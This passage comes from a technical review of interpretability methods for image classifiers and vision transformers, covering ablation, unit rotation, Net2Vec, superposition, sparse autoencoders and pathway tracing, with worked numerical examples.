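Setting a unit to zero removes its information but also passes new information to the layers above. For a snow unit, zero normally means "no snow". *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Spoofing can make the network treat the image as a different one, or put the network in a state that never occurred during training.

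In a small example, a network's score for "ski resort" is the sum of the values of a snow unit and a mountain unit. In photographs of ski resorts, the snow unit has the value 8 and the mountain unit has the value 4. Both are 0 in all other photographs. The network answers "ski resort" if the score is above 5.

| Snow unit | Score for ski resorts | Score for other scenes | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
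| Left alone | 12 | 0 | 100% |
| Set to 0 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| Set to 3 | 7 | 3 | 100% |

In the second and third rows, the snow unit carries no information because its value is the same for every photograph. The mountain unit alone can separate the scenes perfectly, but with the snow unit at zero, no score passes 5. A fall to 50 percent therefore means that the network, as trained, can't use the information about ski resorts in the remaining units, not that they have none.

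Li and Janson propose replacing the output with the constant that does the least damage. For the median component in a language model, this optimal ablation did 11 percent as much damage as replacing the output with zero and 33 percent as much as replacing it with the mean. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), also about language models, points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value.

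Setting units to zero may be less of a problem in convolutional classifiers. Many units are often zero after a ReLU, and Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to zero did less damage than setting them to their mean in networks trained on CIFAR-10. The ski-resort experiment is also somewhat reassuring, since zeroing 492 units lowered accuracy on that class by only 3.7 points. But even if each of the 20 important units is often zero, it can be abnormal for all of them to be zero at once in a photograph full of snow. The fall to 53.5 percent could therefore overstate how much information only those 20 units carry.

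### Units that can replace each other

Redundancy causes the opposite error. If several units respond to the same lamp, removing one may change little even though the network depends on lamps. A large effect is therefore better evidence that the network uses a unit than a small effect is evidence that it doesn't. Later layers can also compensate for a removed unit, and *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) cites this kind of self-repair as a reason ablation can understate a component's role.

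Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, dealt with redundancy in small fully connected networks by removing more and more units in order of selectivity. When they ranked the units of all layers together, selectivity was a poor guide to importance, as Morcos and colleagues had found. When they ranked each layer separately in networks with ReLUs, removing selective units did more damage.

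These results can both be true because selectivity generally rises from layer to layer, while removing a unit often does more damage in early layers. Comparing units across layers can therefore hide a link between selectivity and damage within each layer. This can't fully explain the earlier result, since Morcos and colleagues also examined layers separately. However, they removed only one unit at a time when they tested selectivity.

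Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, tried to measure how replaceable a unit is. They generated a picture that activates one unit while suppressing the others in its layer, then counted how many of the others were still more active than that unit. In a shallow network trained on CIFAR-10, selective units had more of these possible substitutes, especially in early layers. That would explain why removing selective units did little damage, but they found no such link in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. The count is also rough, because units differ in their typical values and a more active unit may not carry the same information.

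### Can a network do without selective units?

Ablation tests a network whose other layers learned to work with the unit in place. It can't show whether the network needed to learn such units at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the training instead. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

```
loss = classification error − α × average class selectivity
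```

A negative α penalises selective units, and a positive α rewards them. These are the results for a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet:

| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | No significant difference from ordinary training |

A network similar to VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10, lost only about 1 point of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of ten. Rewarding selectivity lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy even at the smallest reward tested, and at α = 5 accuracy was about 25 percent.

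The network might have satisfied the penalty by moving the same selectivity into combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that these had become less selective too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the highest selectivity hardly changed. Object units are most common in those two layers, so the experiment provides the weakest evidence in the layers most relevant to concept units.

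Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with dropout on half of the units in its last convolutional layer. The network's accuracy was 2 percent lower than usual. Far fewer units matched a concept, and removing a single unit reduced accuracy on any class much less. In the layer below, though, single units became more important to particular classes.

Neither experiment contradicts the ski-resort result, because a normally trained network can depend heavily on a snow unit even if different training would have produced an equally accurate network without one.

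### Is it the labelled concept that matters?

Suppose removing a snow unit leaves a classifier unable to recognize ski resorts. The unit may also respond to white walls or bright sky, and ablation removes all of these responses. This failure shows that the unit's output matters, but the label "snow" may describe only part of what makes it useful.

The label may also leave out what suppresses the unit. *What is Missing?* (2026) measured how far a unit's activation falls when a small patch showing something else appears in a corner of the image. Units that are important to an ImageNet class because they respond to something in it often also respond to the absence of something found in closely related classes. Such a unit helps rule out the similar class, but labels based on its activation regions describe only what is present. The paper calls this part of its analysis qualitative.

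To show that a classifier uses snow through a snow unit, a researcher has to show that changing the snow changes the unit's activation and that changing the activation changes the classifier's answer. Ablation tests only the second. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested the first by using an image generator to erase the labelled object from photographs while keeping the rest of the scene. For two units in a ResNet-50, erasing a volcano and a steam train reduced the activation almost to zero. The generator sometimes fails to remove the object or adds flaws to the image, so the label may still be correct when the activation does not fall.

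Another way to test the second link is to activate units artificially. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) did this in a model that arranges its units on a sheet, where units that respond to faces cluster together. Activating a face region made the model more likely to perceive faces whatever the input was. Suppressing the 10 percent of units most selective for faces impaired its recognition of faces in particular. These were large groups of units in a model designed to cluster them, so the results don't show that a single concept unit in an ordinary classifier would have the same effect.

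A unit's activity can also fail to match its concept in adversarial images, which are photographs with tiny changes, invisible to people, that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort so that VGG-16 called it a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while units for beds, heads and sofas became more active in places where there were none. Across 1,000 altered images, the units that changed most were those most important to the original class and the new one. This is partly expected, because an attack can change the answer only by changing units that affect it. But it also means a bed unit can help produce the answer "bedroom" when the picture contains no bed.

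## Is a single unit the right thing to label?

Network dissection and most of the methods that followed it label one unit at a time, but the next layer computes weighted sums of many units. A weighted combination of a layer's units is called a direction. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a direction multiplies each of the 256 units' values at a position by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Doing this at every position produces an activation map, so network dissection can label a direction the same way as a unit. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) does this with directions it learns without labels.

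### Are units more meaningful than other directions?

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared units with random directions in a network trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet. For each unit and direction, they looked at the held-out images that gave the highest values. The top digits for one unit shared a diagonal stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top images for a random direction also seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the layer as a whole, and that units are no better than random directions for inspecting it.

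Bau and colleagues set out two hypotheses that could explain why researchers find concept units:

- Any direction will do. Most directions in a layer match some concept, and units do so only because they are directions too.
- Training aligns concepts with units. Directions that match a concept are unusual, and training tends to place them on single units.

Suppose any direction, meaning any weighted combination of the 256 units, represents a concept as well as a single unit does. The label "lamp" may still be accurate, but researchers would have no special reason to study that unit rather than another combination.

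### Rotating a layer

To choose between the hypotheses, Bau and colleagues replaced all the units of a layer with random combinations of them and counted the concepts again. They used the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places205:

1. Fill a 256 by 256 matrix with random numbers, then adjust its rows so that each has length 1 and all are at right angles to each other. The result is a random rotation, Q.
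2. At every position of the map, multiply the 256 values by Q. This gives 256 new values, each a mixture of all the old ones.
3. Run network dissection on the new values as if they were units, and count the unique detectors.

A rotation loses no information because multiplying by the transposed matrix Qᵀ reverses it. Let f(x) be the layer's values for an image x, and let g be the rest of the network. Define a new upper part, g′, that first reverses the rotation:

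```
rotated values:    r = Q f(x)
new upper part:    g′(r) = g(Qᵀ r)

g′(r) = g(Qᵀ Q f(x)) = g(f(x))     because Qᵀ Q = I
```

The rotated network therefore gives exactly the same answer as the original for every image. An example with two units shows what can change. Unit 1 responds to lamps and unit 2 to trees, and the rotation has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6):

| What is at the position | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | New unit 1 | New unit 2 |
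|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 10 | 0 | 6 | −8 |
| Tree | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Bare wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any threshold that lets lamps activate new unit 1 lets trees activate it too, and new unit 2 has a lower value for lamps than for a bare wall. With a high threshold, the best label for both new units is "tree", so the layer now has one unique detector instead of two. The layer still contains the information about lamps, since 0.6 × 6 − 0.8 × (−8) = 10 recovers the old value of unit 1.

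With 256 units, the mixing is much more thorough. The squares of the weights in each row add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 in size. A lamp unit with a value of 16 therefore typically adds or subtracts only about 1 in each new unit, and the other 255 original units contribute too.

In AlexNet, the rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80 percent. Bau and colleagues also rotated the layer only part of the way from its original units towards the random ones, and found fewer unique detectors as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other copies of AlexNet, one trained on Places365 and one on ImageNet, and the count fell in both.

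This is strong evidence against the idea that any direction is as good to label as a single unit. Some of the fall could come from differences in scale, though. If a few units have typical values ten times higher than the rest, they will dominate most random mixtures, and many new units will match the same few concepts. Giving all the units the same scale before rotating them would show how much of the fall comes from this.

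The result also suggests why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. Zhou and colleagues show a rotated unit that matches heads and has highly consistent top images, but its IoU over the whole data set is lower than that of the best original head unit. A mixture of units can look consistent in its top images even if it misses most heads.

### Does the network need its concepts on single units?

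The algebra proves that an equally accurate rotated network exists, but not that training could find one. Zhou and colleagues therefore took an AlexNet trained on Places365, froze its convolutional layers and trained the three fully connected layers again from scratch. They did this once with the frozen layers' output as it was and once with a random rotation applied to it:

| Version | Accuracy |
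|---|---|
| Before retraining | 50.3% |
| Retrained on the original values | 51.9% |
| Retrained on the rotated values | 51.7% |

The upper layers learned almost equally well from the rotated values, so concepts don't have to be represented by single units for those layers to use them. This fits the experiments described earlier in which networks with less selective units remained accurate.

It is less clear why training would align concepts with units. One possible reason is the ReLU, which acts on each unit separately. If one unit carries the lamp signal, the ReLU can remove that unit's weak responses to everything else. It can't do this for a signal spread over many units without affecting the other signals those units carry.

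AlexNet also lost many of its detectors when batch normalisation was added, though its accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0 to 50.5 percent. Zhou and colleagues suspect that by evening out the scale of the activations, batch normalisation lets the network rotate its layers easily during training. This would affect concept units much as a random rotation does. They describe this as an intuition, and they didn't test it by looking for the missing concepts in other directions.

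ResNet and DenseNet also give reason to doubt that batch normalisation generally has this effect. Both use it and had the most unique detectors in the comparison of architectures, though perhaps only because their last layers are so wide.

### Are there better directions than units?

Comparing units with random directions is a weak test, because a unit could match lamps far better than a random direction does and still match them worse than a carefully chosen one.

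Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, searched for a rotation that makes a layer easier to interpret. They reasoned that a patch of a photograph shows only a few of the things a network can recognise. A patch of a red car, for example, is not white, and it is not a plane or sky. Their method therefore uses no concept labels and adjusts a set of directions, at right angles to each other, until the layer's values exceed the thresholds for only a few directions at any position.

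They then labelled the directions with network dissection. The learned directions did better than the original units in several well-known networks, on measures based on the number of concepts matched and the quality of the matches. So although a random rotation makes the layer harder to interpret, some rotations make it easier. Training aligns the units with concepts only partially.

If labels are available, researchers can search for the best direction for each concept. *Net2Vec* does this with the pixel-by-pixel labels in Broden. For each concept it learns one weight wₖ per unit, and marks a pixel as part of the concept if:

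```
sum over units of  wₖ × (1 if unit k is above its threshold, otherwise 0)  >  0
```

Each active unit adds its weight to a pixel's total. Suppose the weights for "dog" are 2 for a unit that activates on animal heads, 1 for a fur unit and −3 for a cushion unit. A pixel where only the fur unit is active has a total of 1 and counts as dog. If the cushion unit is active there too, the total is −2 and the pixel doesn't count.

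The table shows the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well on new images as the best single unit in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet:

| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the concept's pixels | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Say whether the image contains the concept | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

Single units came closest to matching combinations of units in the last layer, where they did better for about a quarter of the concepts on the first task. However, most of these concepts had few training examples or covered less than 1 percent of the image. The combinations probably did worse on them because their weights were hard to learn, so these cases are weak evidence for single units.

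Marking pixels worked best with about 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. That is more than one but, except for colours, far fewer than the whole layer. Units with large weights also tended to match the concept well on their own. For 82 percent of the concepts in the last layer, a unit's weight (with negative weights counted as zero) correlated significantly with its own IoU.

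Combinations of units helped most in self-supervised networks, where they did five to six times as well as single units, compared with two to four times in networks trained on labels. Self-supervised networks may therefore appear to have few object detectors partly because they represent some objects across several units. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) makes a related criticism of network dissection, that examining only individual units can hide differences between networks that spread their concepts to different degrees.

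A learned combination of units shows that the layer contains enough information to find a concept. But the classifier may not use that combination, since *Net2Vec* fit the weights to human labels.

### Do groups of units represent parts?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, found combinations without using part labels. They borrowed the idea of population coding from neuroscience, where the activity of many cells together represents something that no single cell does. Their method, applied to a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, has three steps:

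1. Take photographs of one kind of vehicle, such as cars, and record the values of all the units at randomly chosen positions of the map. Scale each list of values to length 1.
2. Group similar lists into clusters.
3. Use each cluster as a part detector, which responds when the values at a position are close enough to the cluster's centre.

Such a detector is a direction with a threshold. If a is the list of the units' values at one position, scaled to length 1, and c is a cluster's centre, the squared distance between them is 1 + |c|² − 2 (a · c). Only the last term changes with position, and a · c is a weighted sum of the scaled values.

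Wang and colleagues marked the parts of six kinds of vehicle and compared the best cluster for each part with the best single unit. These are the mean average precisions for four of them:

| Vehicle | Best single unit | Best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Car (35 parts) | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Aeroplane (17 parts) | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Motorbike | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Bus | 0.43 | 0.53 |

The clusters did better than the single units even though there were fewer of them, 176 for cars compared with 512 units in the layer. But they had an advantage because Wang and colleagues built them from photographs of a single kind of vehicle, while the network uses its units to recognize a thousand classes.

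Many clusters still responded to more than one part, usually parts that look alike, such as the front and side windows of a car. A combination of units can therefore be a better detector than any single unit in it, even if it doesn't correspond to just one named part.

### More features than units

*Net2Vec* gives a reason to expect combinations of units to represent concepts, because a layer usually has far fewer units than there are concepts the network may need. If every concept had its own unit, AlexNet's last convolutional layer could represent only 256 concepts. A rotation doesn't remove this limit, because a 256-dimensional space has at most 256 directions at right angles to each other.

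The superposition hypothesis says that networks get around the limit by using directions that are not at right angles. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes this as encoding more features than the layer has dimensions, where a feature is something in the input that the network represents. In this example, four units represent six features, each by a different pair of units:

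| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Dog | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Bed | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Sky | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Every unit is polysemantic. Unit 1, for instance, responds equally to lamps, dogs and beds. The next layer can still detect lamps by adding units 1 and 2 and subtracting units 3 and 4. The result is 20 for a lamp, −20 for a tree and 0 for everything else, and a ReLU sets the negative value to 0.

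The scheme fails if certain features occur together. A lamp and a tree at the same position would set all four units to 10, and so would a dog and a car, so the lamp sum is 0 in both cases. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once, which is often true of a small patch of a photograph.

Network dissection could give these four units at most four different labels, although the layer represents six features. If the features were equally common and every response exceeded the threshold, "lamp" and unit 1 would have an IoU of 33 percent, even though the layer represents lamps perfectly.

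Superposition would explain why so many units are polysemantic, but finding polysemantic units doesn't prove superposition, since the things a unit responds to may share a visual pattern that has no name. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* also gives a reason to doubt that a feature is simply a direction. In a network with ReLUs, doubling a layer's values can switch units in later layers on or off as well as strengthen the feature, so the same direction may have different effects at different strengths.

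### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders try to recover such features without labels. An encoder turns the d values x at one position into a much longer list of features f, and a decoder rebuilds the original values from that list:

```
f  =  ReLU( W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc )
x̂  =  W_dec f + b_dec

loss  =  |x − x̂|²  +  λ × (sum of the features)
```

Training adjusts the two matrices and the constants b to make the loss small. The first term is smaller when the reconstruction is more accurate. The second term keeps most features at zero, and λ sets the strength of this effect. In the four-unit example, an autoencoder with six features could describe a lamp with one active feature instead of two active units. This would make the second term smaller if the autoencoder's decoder weights have a fixed length.

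In vision, researchers mostly train these autoencoders on transformers, and the values come from image patches, as in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 16,384 features on 100 million patches from ImageNet photographs, using the last layer of DINOv3. They then tested how well single features pick out the patches that belong to each object class in ADE20K, whose outlines come from people. This is the closest of the recent tests to network dissection:

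| Method | Mean average precision | Classes with average precision of at least 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering (k-means) | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 0.224 | 26.4% |
| Improved sparse autoencoder | 0.389 | 57.6% |

The improved version keeps only the 64 largest features for each patch. It also has to reconstruct the values from shortened versions of its feature list, which encourages general features near the start. A longer list of candidates can't fully explain the autoencoders' lead, because k-means also had 16,384 candidates and did worst. Beattie and colleagues found that, in photographs of fish, common body parts had better matches than rare ones.

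The other methods in this table also combine dimensions, so the table doesn't show how much autoencoders improve on single dimensions. Two studies mentioned earlier made that comparison, one using human ratings and the other using generated pictures, and both found the autoencoder features easier to interpret. Neither study scored the features against outlined objects. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* warns that matching a listed concept and being easy for people to interpret don't always go together, so evidence of one can't replace evidence of the other.

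One concept can still be spread over several autoencoder features. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared features from CLIP and DINOv2 with human labels for whole images, such as the colours and patterns of birds. They matched each label first with the best single feature and then with a group of up to three features. To build a group, they chose the best feature, set aside the images it accounted for, and looked for the feature that best matched the rest.

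For CLIP, groups of features matched the labels better than single features did with every type of autoencoder tested. One reason is feature splitting, in which an autoencoder divides a concept among several narrower features. The groups still scored well below a classifier trained on the labels using all of the network's output values.

Klotz and colleagues also tested whether the matched features respond to the labelled concept itself. They used an image generator to change one thing in a photograph, such as a bird's breast from solid to spotted, and checked which features switched on or off. If the features for "spotted" become active in an extra 30 percent of images and those for "solid" become inactive in 20 percent, the score is 0.30 − (−0.20) = 0.50. Untrained autoencoders scored close to zero.

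For one common type of autoencoder, increasing the number of features up to 2,048 kept improving the match with the bird labels, but the score on edited photographs peaked early and then fell sharply. Some features in the larger autoencoders probably matched things that merely occur alongside the labelled concept. The researchers recommend autoencoders of moderate size.

A labelling method can also use groups of ordinary units. Bouanani and colleagues report that only about 20 percent of units were explainable by the criteria of FALCON, an earlier method, which then used groups of units that activate together. The search for groups was sensitive to its settings, which is one reason Bouanani and colleagues label single units or features instead.

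A single unit in a convolutional classifier is a reasonable starting point for labeling. It needs no extra training, and it matches concepts far better than a random direction does. But the absence of a lamp unit is poor evidence that a layer doesn't represent lamps.

### What changes in vision transformers?

In a vision transformer, taking the same dimension from every image patch gives a grid that looks like an activation map. Computing an autoencoder feature for every patch gives a similar grid. Some transformers also keep a few extra lists of numbers that don't belong to any patch, and Beattie and colleagues discarded these.

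The resemblance to an activation map is misleading because patches exchange information. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every patch take in a weighted average of values from all the patches. Suppose a photograph has three patches, and only the one with pills has a value of 10 for some pattern:

| Patch | Own value | Share of attention paid to the pills | Value received |
|---|---|---|---|
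| Pills | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Floor | 0 | 80% | 8 |
| Face | 0 | 10% | 1 |

A feature in a later layer that responds to the received value would be most active on the floor, even though the pills caused the response. The "Despair" feature described earlier behaves in much the same way. No receptive field limits how far attention can reach, so the cause can be anywhere in the photograph.

Methods that ignore location, such as CLIP-Dissect and LINE, avoid the problem. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) labels transformer units with CLIP-Dissect and keeps only labels whose similarity scores exceed a threshold, because some units may not have a clear meaning. In a test by Zaigrajew and colleagues, pictures generated from CLIP-Dissect's labels activated the unit more than unrelated pictures did 87 to 90 percent of the time in ResNets trained on ImageNet, but only 74 to 76 percent of the time in two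 transformers. With LINE's labels, the figure for the transformers was 94 percent, so a poor label doesn't always mean that the unit has no clear concept.

The patches where a transformer feature is active still give some information about what activates it. Otherwise, the features that Beattie and colleagues tested could not have matched the outlines of so many objects. But even a close match doesn't establish what activates the feature, because one that is active on lamp patches may depend on information those patches took in from the bed beside them. To find out, a researcher has to cover the bed or trace the response back through the attention layers to the pixels.

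## How does tracing pathways divide an image into parts?

Backward methods such as relevance propagation start from one unit and identify the pixels that contributed to its response. Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, instead trace each pixel forward through the network and calculate how strongly it reaches every unit in every layer. Pixels whose strongest pathways lead to the same unit form a part of the image.

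A pathway in this method consists of all the routes from one pixel to one unit, each passing through one entry of one activation map per layer. Tracing it uses only the trained filters and the network's response to a single photograph, so it needs no concept labels, outlined images or further training. Lyu and colleagues consider this an advantage over labelling units, which in their view shows what a unit responds to but not how the network produces the response.

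### From one pixel to every unit

The method has seven steps:

1. Take the pixel's colour values as the starting strengths, one for each of the three channels.
2. Spread these strengths to every entry of the next layer that the pixel can affect. For each unit, rotate the trained filter by 180 degrees, add 1 to all its weights, multiply the strengths by the result and add up over the channels.
3. Set the strength to zero at every entry where the ReLU gave zero when the network processed this photograph.
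4. At a pooling layer, keep only the strengths at entries that supplied the maximum of their block.
5. Optionally, set the strengths to zero in all units except those most important to the classification.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 up to the last pooling layer.
7. In each layer, add up the strengths over all the entries of a unit's map. This gives one number for each pair of pixel and unit.

If P(c) is the strength that has reached channel c, and R(u, c) is the rotated filter that connects c to unit u, step 2 is:

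```
P(u) = sum over channels c of  P(c) × (R(u, c) + 1)
```

The rotation is needed because a filter gathers values, while the method spreads them. Take a single row of pixels and a filter with the weights 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. The entry to the right of a pixel has that pixel on its left, so it multiplies the pixel by the filter's left weight, 0.2. The entry to the left uses the right weight, −0.1. Seen from the pixel, the weights are therefore in reverse order. Here is one step for a pixel with the value 0.5:

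```
entry                        left     centre    right
rotated filter               −0.1      0.1       0.2
× 0.5, without adding 1      −0.05     0.05      0.10
× 0.5, with 1 added           0.45     0.55      0.60
ReLU output above zero?       no       yes       yes
strength after the mask       0        0.55      0.60      total 1.15
```

With 3-by-3 filters, a pixel affects 3 by 3 entries in the first layer and 5 by 5 in the second. Pooling then shrinks this area to 3 by 3. The masks in steps 3 and 4 are the same for every pixel in a photograph but differ between photographs.

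### From strengths to parts

The next step is to find the strongest pathways for each pixel. Suppose a layer has three units and the image has four pixels:

| Pixel | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 6 | 8 |

If we keep only the strongest pathway for each pixel, A and B form the part for unit 1, C the part for unit 2 and D the part for unit 3. If we keep two pathways per pixel, the part for unit 2 covers all four pixels, so it overlaps the other two parts. Lyu and colleagues usually keep three pathways per pixel, so their parts overlap.

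The method compares each pixel's pathways to different units, so a part doesn't show which pixels reach a unit most strongly. With one pathway per pixel, for example, unit 2's part consists of pixel C alone, even though unit 2 receives more from pixel A. Every pixel, including those in the background, ends up in some part because one of its pathways is always the strongest or tied for strongest.

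The parts have no names, and nothing in the method makes them correspond to wheels or windows. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the parts do not always match those a person would recognise.

Taking each pixel's largest strength (9, 8, 7 and 8 in the example) also gives a saliency map, which is meant to show the important regions of the photograph. Dividing the area of each part by the area of the image gives a code for the whole network. Lyu and colleagues call this code the portion-hot representation. VGG-16 has 4,224 units in its 13 convolutional layers and 1,472 maps in its five pooling layers, so its code has 5,696 numbers.

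### What does adding 1 do?

Lyu and colleagues add 1 so that pathways become stronger from layer to layer. It also changes what the strengths measure. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5 in all three channels, and two units have these weights for it:

| | Weights | Strength without adding 1 | Strength with 1 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.05, 0.02, −0.03 | 0.02 | 1.52 |
| Unit 2 | −0.04, 0.01, 0.02 | −0.005 | 1.495 |

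Without the 1, the pixel raises the value of unit 1 and lowers the value of unit 2. With it, both strengths are positive and differ by less than 2 percent. The order of the two units stays the same because the extra amount is the same for both:

```
sum of P(c) × (R(u, c) + 1)  =  sum of P(c) × R(u, c)  +  sum of P(c)
                                differs between units     same for every unit
```

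The masks can change the order, though, because each unit receives the shared amount once for every entry that is open, meaning not blocked by a mask. In this example, the shared amount is 1.5 and the pixel can reach nine entries of each unit:

| | Open entries | Filter term per open entry | Total without adding 1 | Total with 1 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 4.95 |
| Unit B | 9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 13.59 |

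The pixel contributes five times as much to unit A as to unit B, but the method assigns it to unit B.

The imbalance is likely to grow in later layers, which have more channels. Suppose a strength of 1 arrives from each of 512 channels, and the weights have a typical size of 0.02 with random signs. The weighted sum would typically be about 0.02 × √512 = 0.45, compared with a shared amount of 512. The trained filters would therefore mostly affect comparisons between units that have almost the same number of open routes.

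Without the 1, the method would be close to an established one. For fixed masks, the network is a series of weighted sums, so the strength would be the pixel's value multiplied by the gradient of the unit's total activation. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) note in *When Explanations Lie* that basic relevance propagation gives the same product in networks with only ReLUs, max pooling and weighted sums. Apart from the biases, the strengths from all the pixels would add up to the unit's total activation.

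When 1 is added to the weights, the contributions no longer add up to the unit's value. In the earlier example of relevance propagation, two inputs contributed 6 and 4 to a unit's value of 10. With the added 1, they get 8 each, for a total of 16. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the sign of every route's contribution, so the contributions add up exactly to the difference between the network's output and its output for a baseline image.

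### Could the masks alone produce parts?

The published equations imply that they could, at least in the earlier layers. This is an inference from the equations, not a result that Lyu and colleagues report. If every filter weight were zero, the strength would be:

```
(sum of the pixel's colour values) × (number of open routes from the pixel to the unit)
```

The first factor is the same for every unit, so only the number of open routes would determine which unit a pixel belongs to. Neighbouring pixels share most of their routes and would tend to belong to the same unit, which would divide the image into connected regions. Many units would tie, so the method would also need a tie-breaking rule.

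These regions would still depend on what the network had learned, because the trained filters determine where the ReLU outputs zero. But the method would use only whether a unit was active at each position, not how active it was or which pixels activated it.

In *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied the two factors separately. They counted open routes by setting every weight to 1 and passing an image of ones through the network. In a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, the number of routes to an entry had almost no relation to its value before the ReLU, with rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.04 in all 13 convolutional layers.

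The pattern of active and inactive entries (the mask) was much more informative than the sizes of the positive values. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, Jung and colleagues replaced every positive value in the last convolutional layer with the same constant, and accuracy stayed close to that of the original network. Parts derived from the masks alone could therefore differ between classes.

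The argument does not extend to the last layers of the network when the images are small. For an image of 32 by 32 pixels, the maps in the last group of VGG-16 have only 2 by 2 entries, so a 3-by-3 filter at any entry covers all four. With filter weights of zero, each open entry would receive the same strength from a given pixel, and the order of the units by strength would be the same for every pixel. The masks alone would then not divide the image, so any division in these layers has to come from the small differences between filters.

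Dark pixels cause a related problem. Programs often subtract the average colour from a photograph before passing it to VGG-16, which makes the values of dark pixels negative. Multiplying a negative value by a filter plus 1 usually gives a negative strength, and the largest negative strength is the one closest to zero. A dark pixel could therefore belong to the unit with the fewest open routes, or to one that is inactive everywhere.

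### Fewer parts in deeper layers

Lyu and colleagues started with a VGG-16 whose weights came from ImageNet and trained it separately on three collections of small images:

| Collection | Images | Input size | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | Photographs in 10 classes | 32 × 32 | 83% accuracy |
| MNIST | Single handwritten digits | 28 × 28 | 98% accuracy |
| M2NIST | Up to three MNIST digits in one image | 48 × 48 | 56% precision, 58% recall |

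In one example, the pathways at layer 2 (in the paper's numbering) divide a CIFAR photograph of a car into at least five parts, of which the figure shows only the five largest. At the last pooling layer, they divide it into about three. Lyu and colleagues relate this to earlier work on units, which described information as scattered in the early layers and more concentrated in the later ones.

The arithmetic could also produce much of this decline. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a product of matrices without negative entries approaches rank one as the number of matrices grows. If the matrix of pathway strengths were rank one, the strength between pixel i and unit u would be aᵢ × bᵤ. The unit with the largest bᵤ would then be the strongest for every pixel, so the whole image would be one part.

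Trained weights are rarely below −1, so adding 1 to the filters leaves almost no negative entries, and the masks contain only zeros and ones. The number of parts should therefore tend to fall with depth, whatever the network has learned. The theorem concerns an infinite sequence of matrices, and Sixt and colleagues note that convolutional layers converge more slowly than fully connected ones. But they also found the effect in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, where a version of relevance propagation that passes back only positive contributions gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph.

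Lyu and colleagues also compared images of the same class. For each image, they noted which unit had the largest part in each of the 18 layers and drew the sequence as a line. The lines for six photographs from one CIFAR class were more alike than the lines for ten photographs from ten different classes. The same was true of MNIST digits. The evidence is a visual comparison of a few plots.

Across the six photographs, the part for unit 127 in an early layer is background in different orientations, which shows that photographs of the same class can share a part that does not belong to the object. (The text places unit 127 in the first pooling layer, but that layer has only 64 maps, so the unit probably belongs to the layer after that.)

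### Do strong pathways lead to important units?

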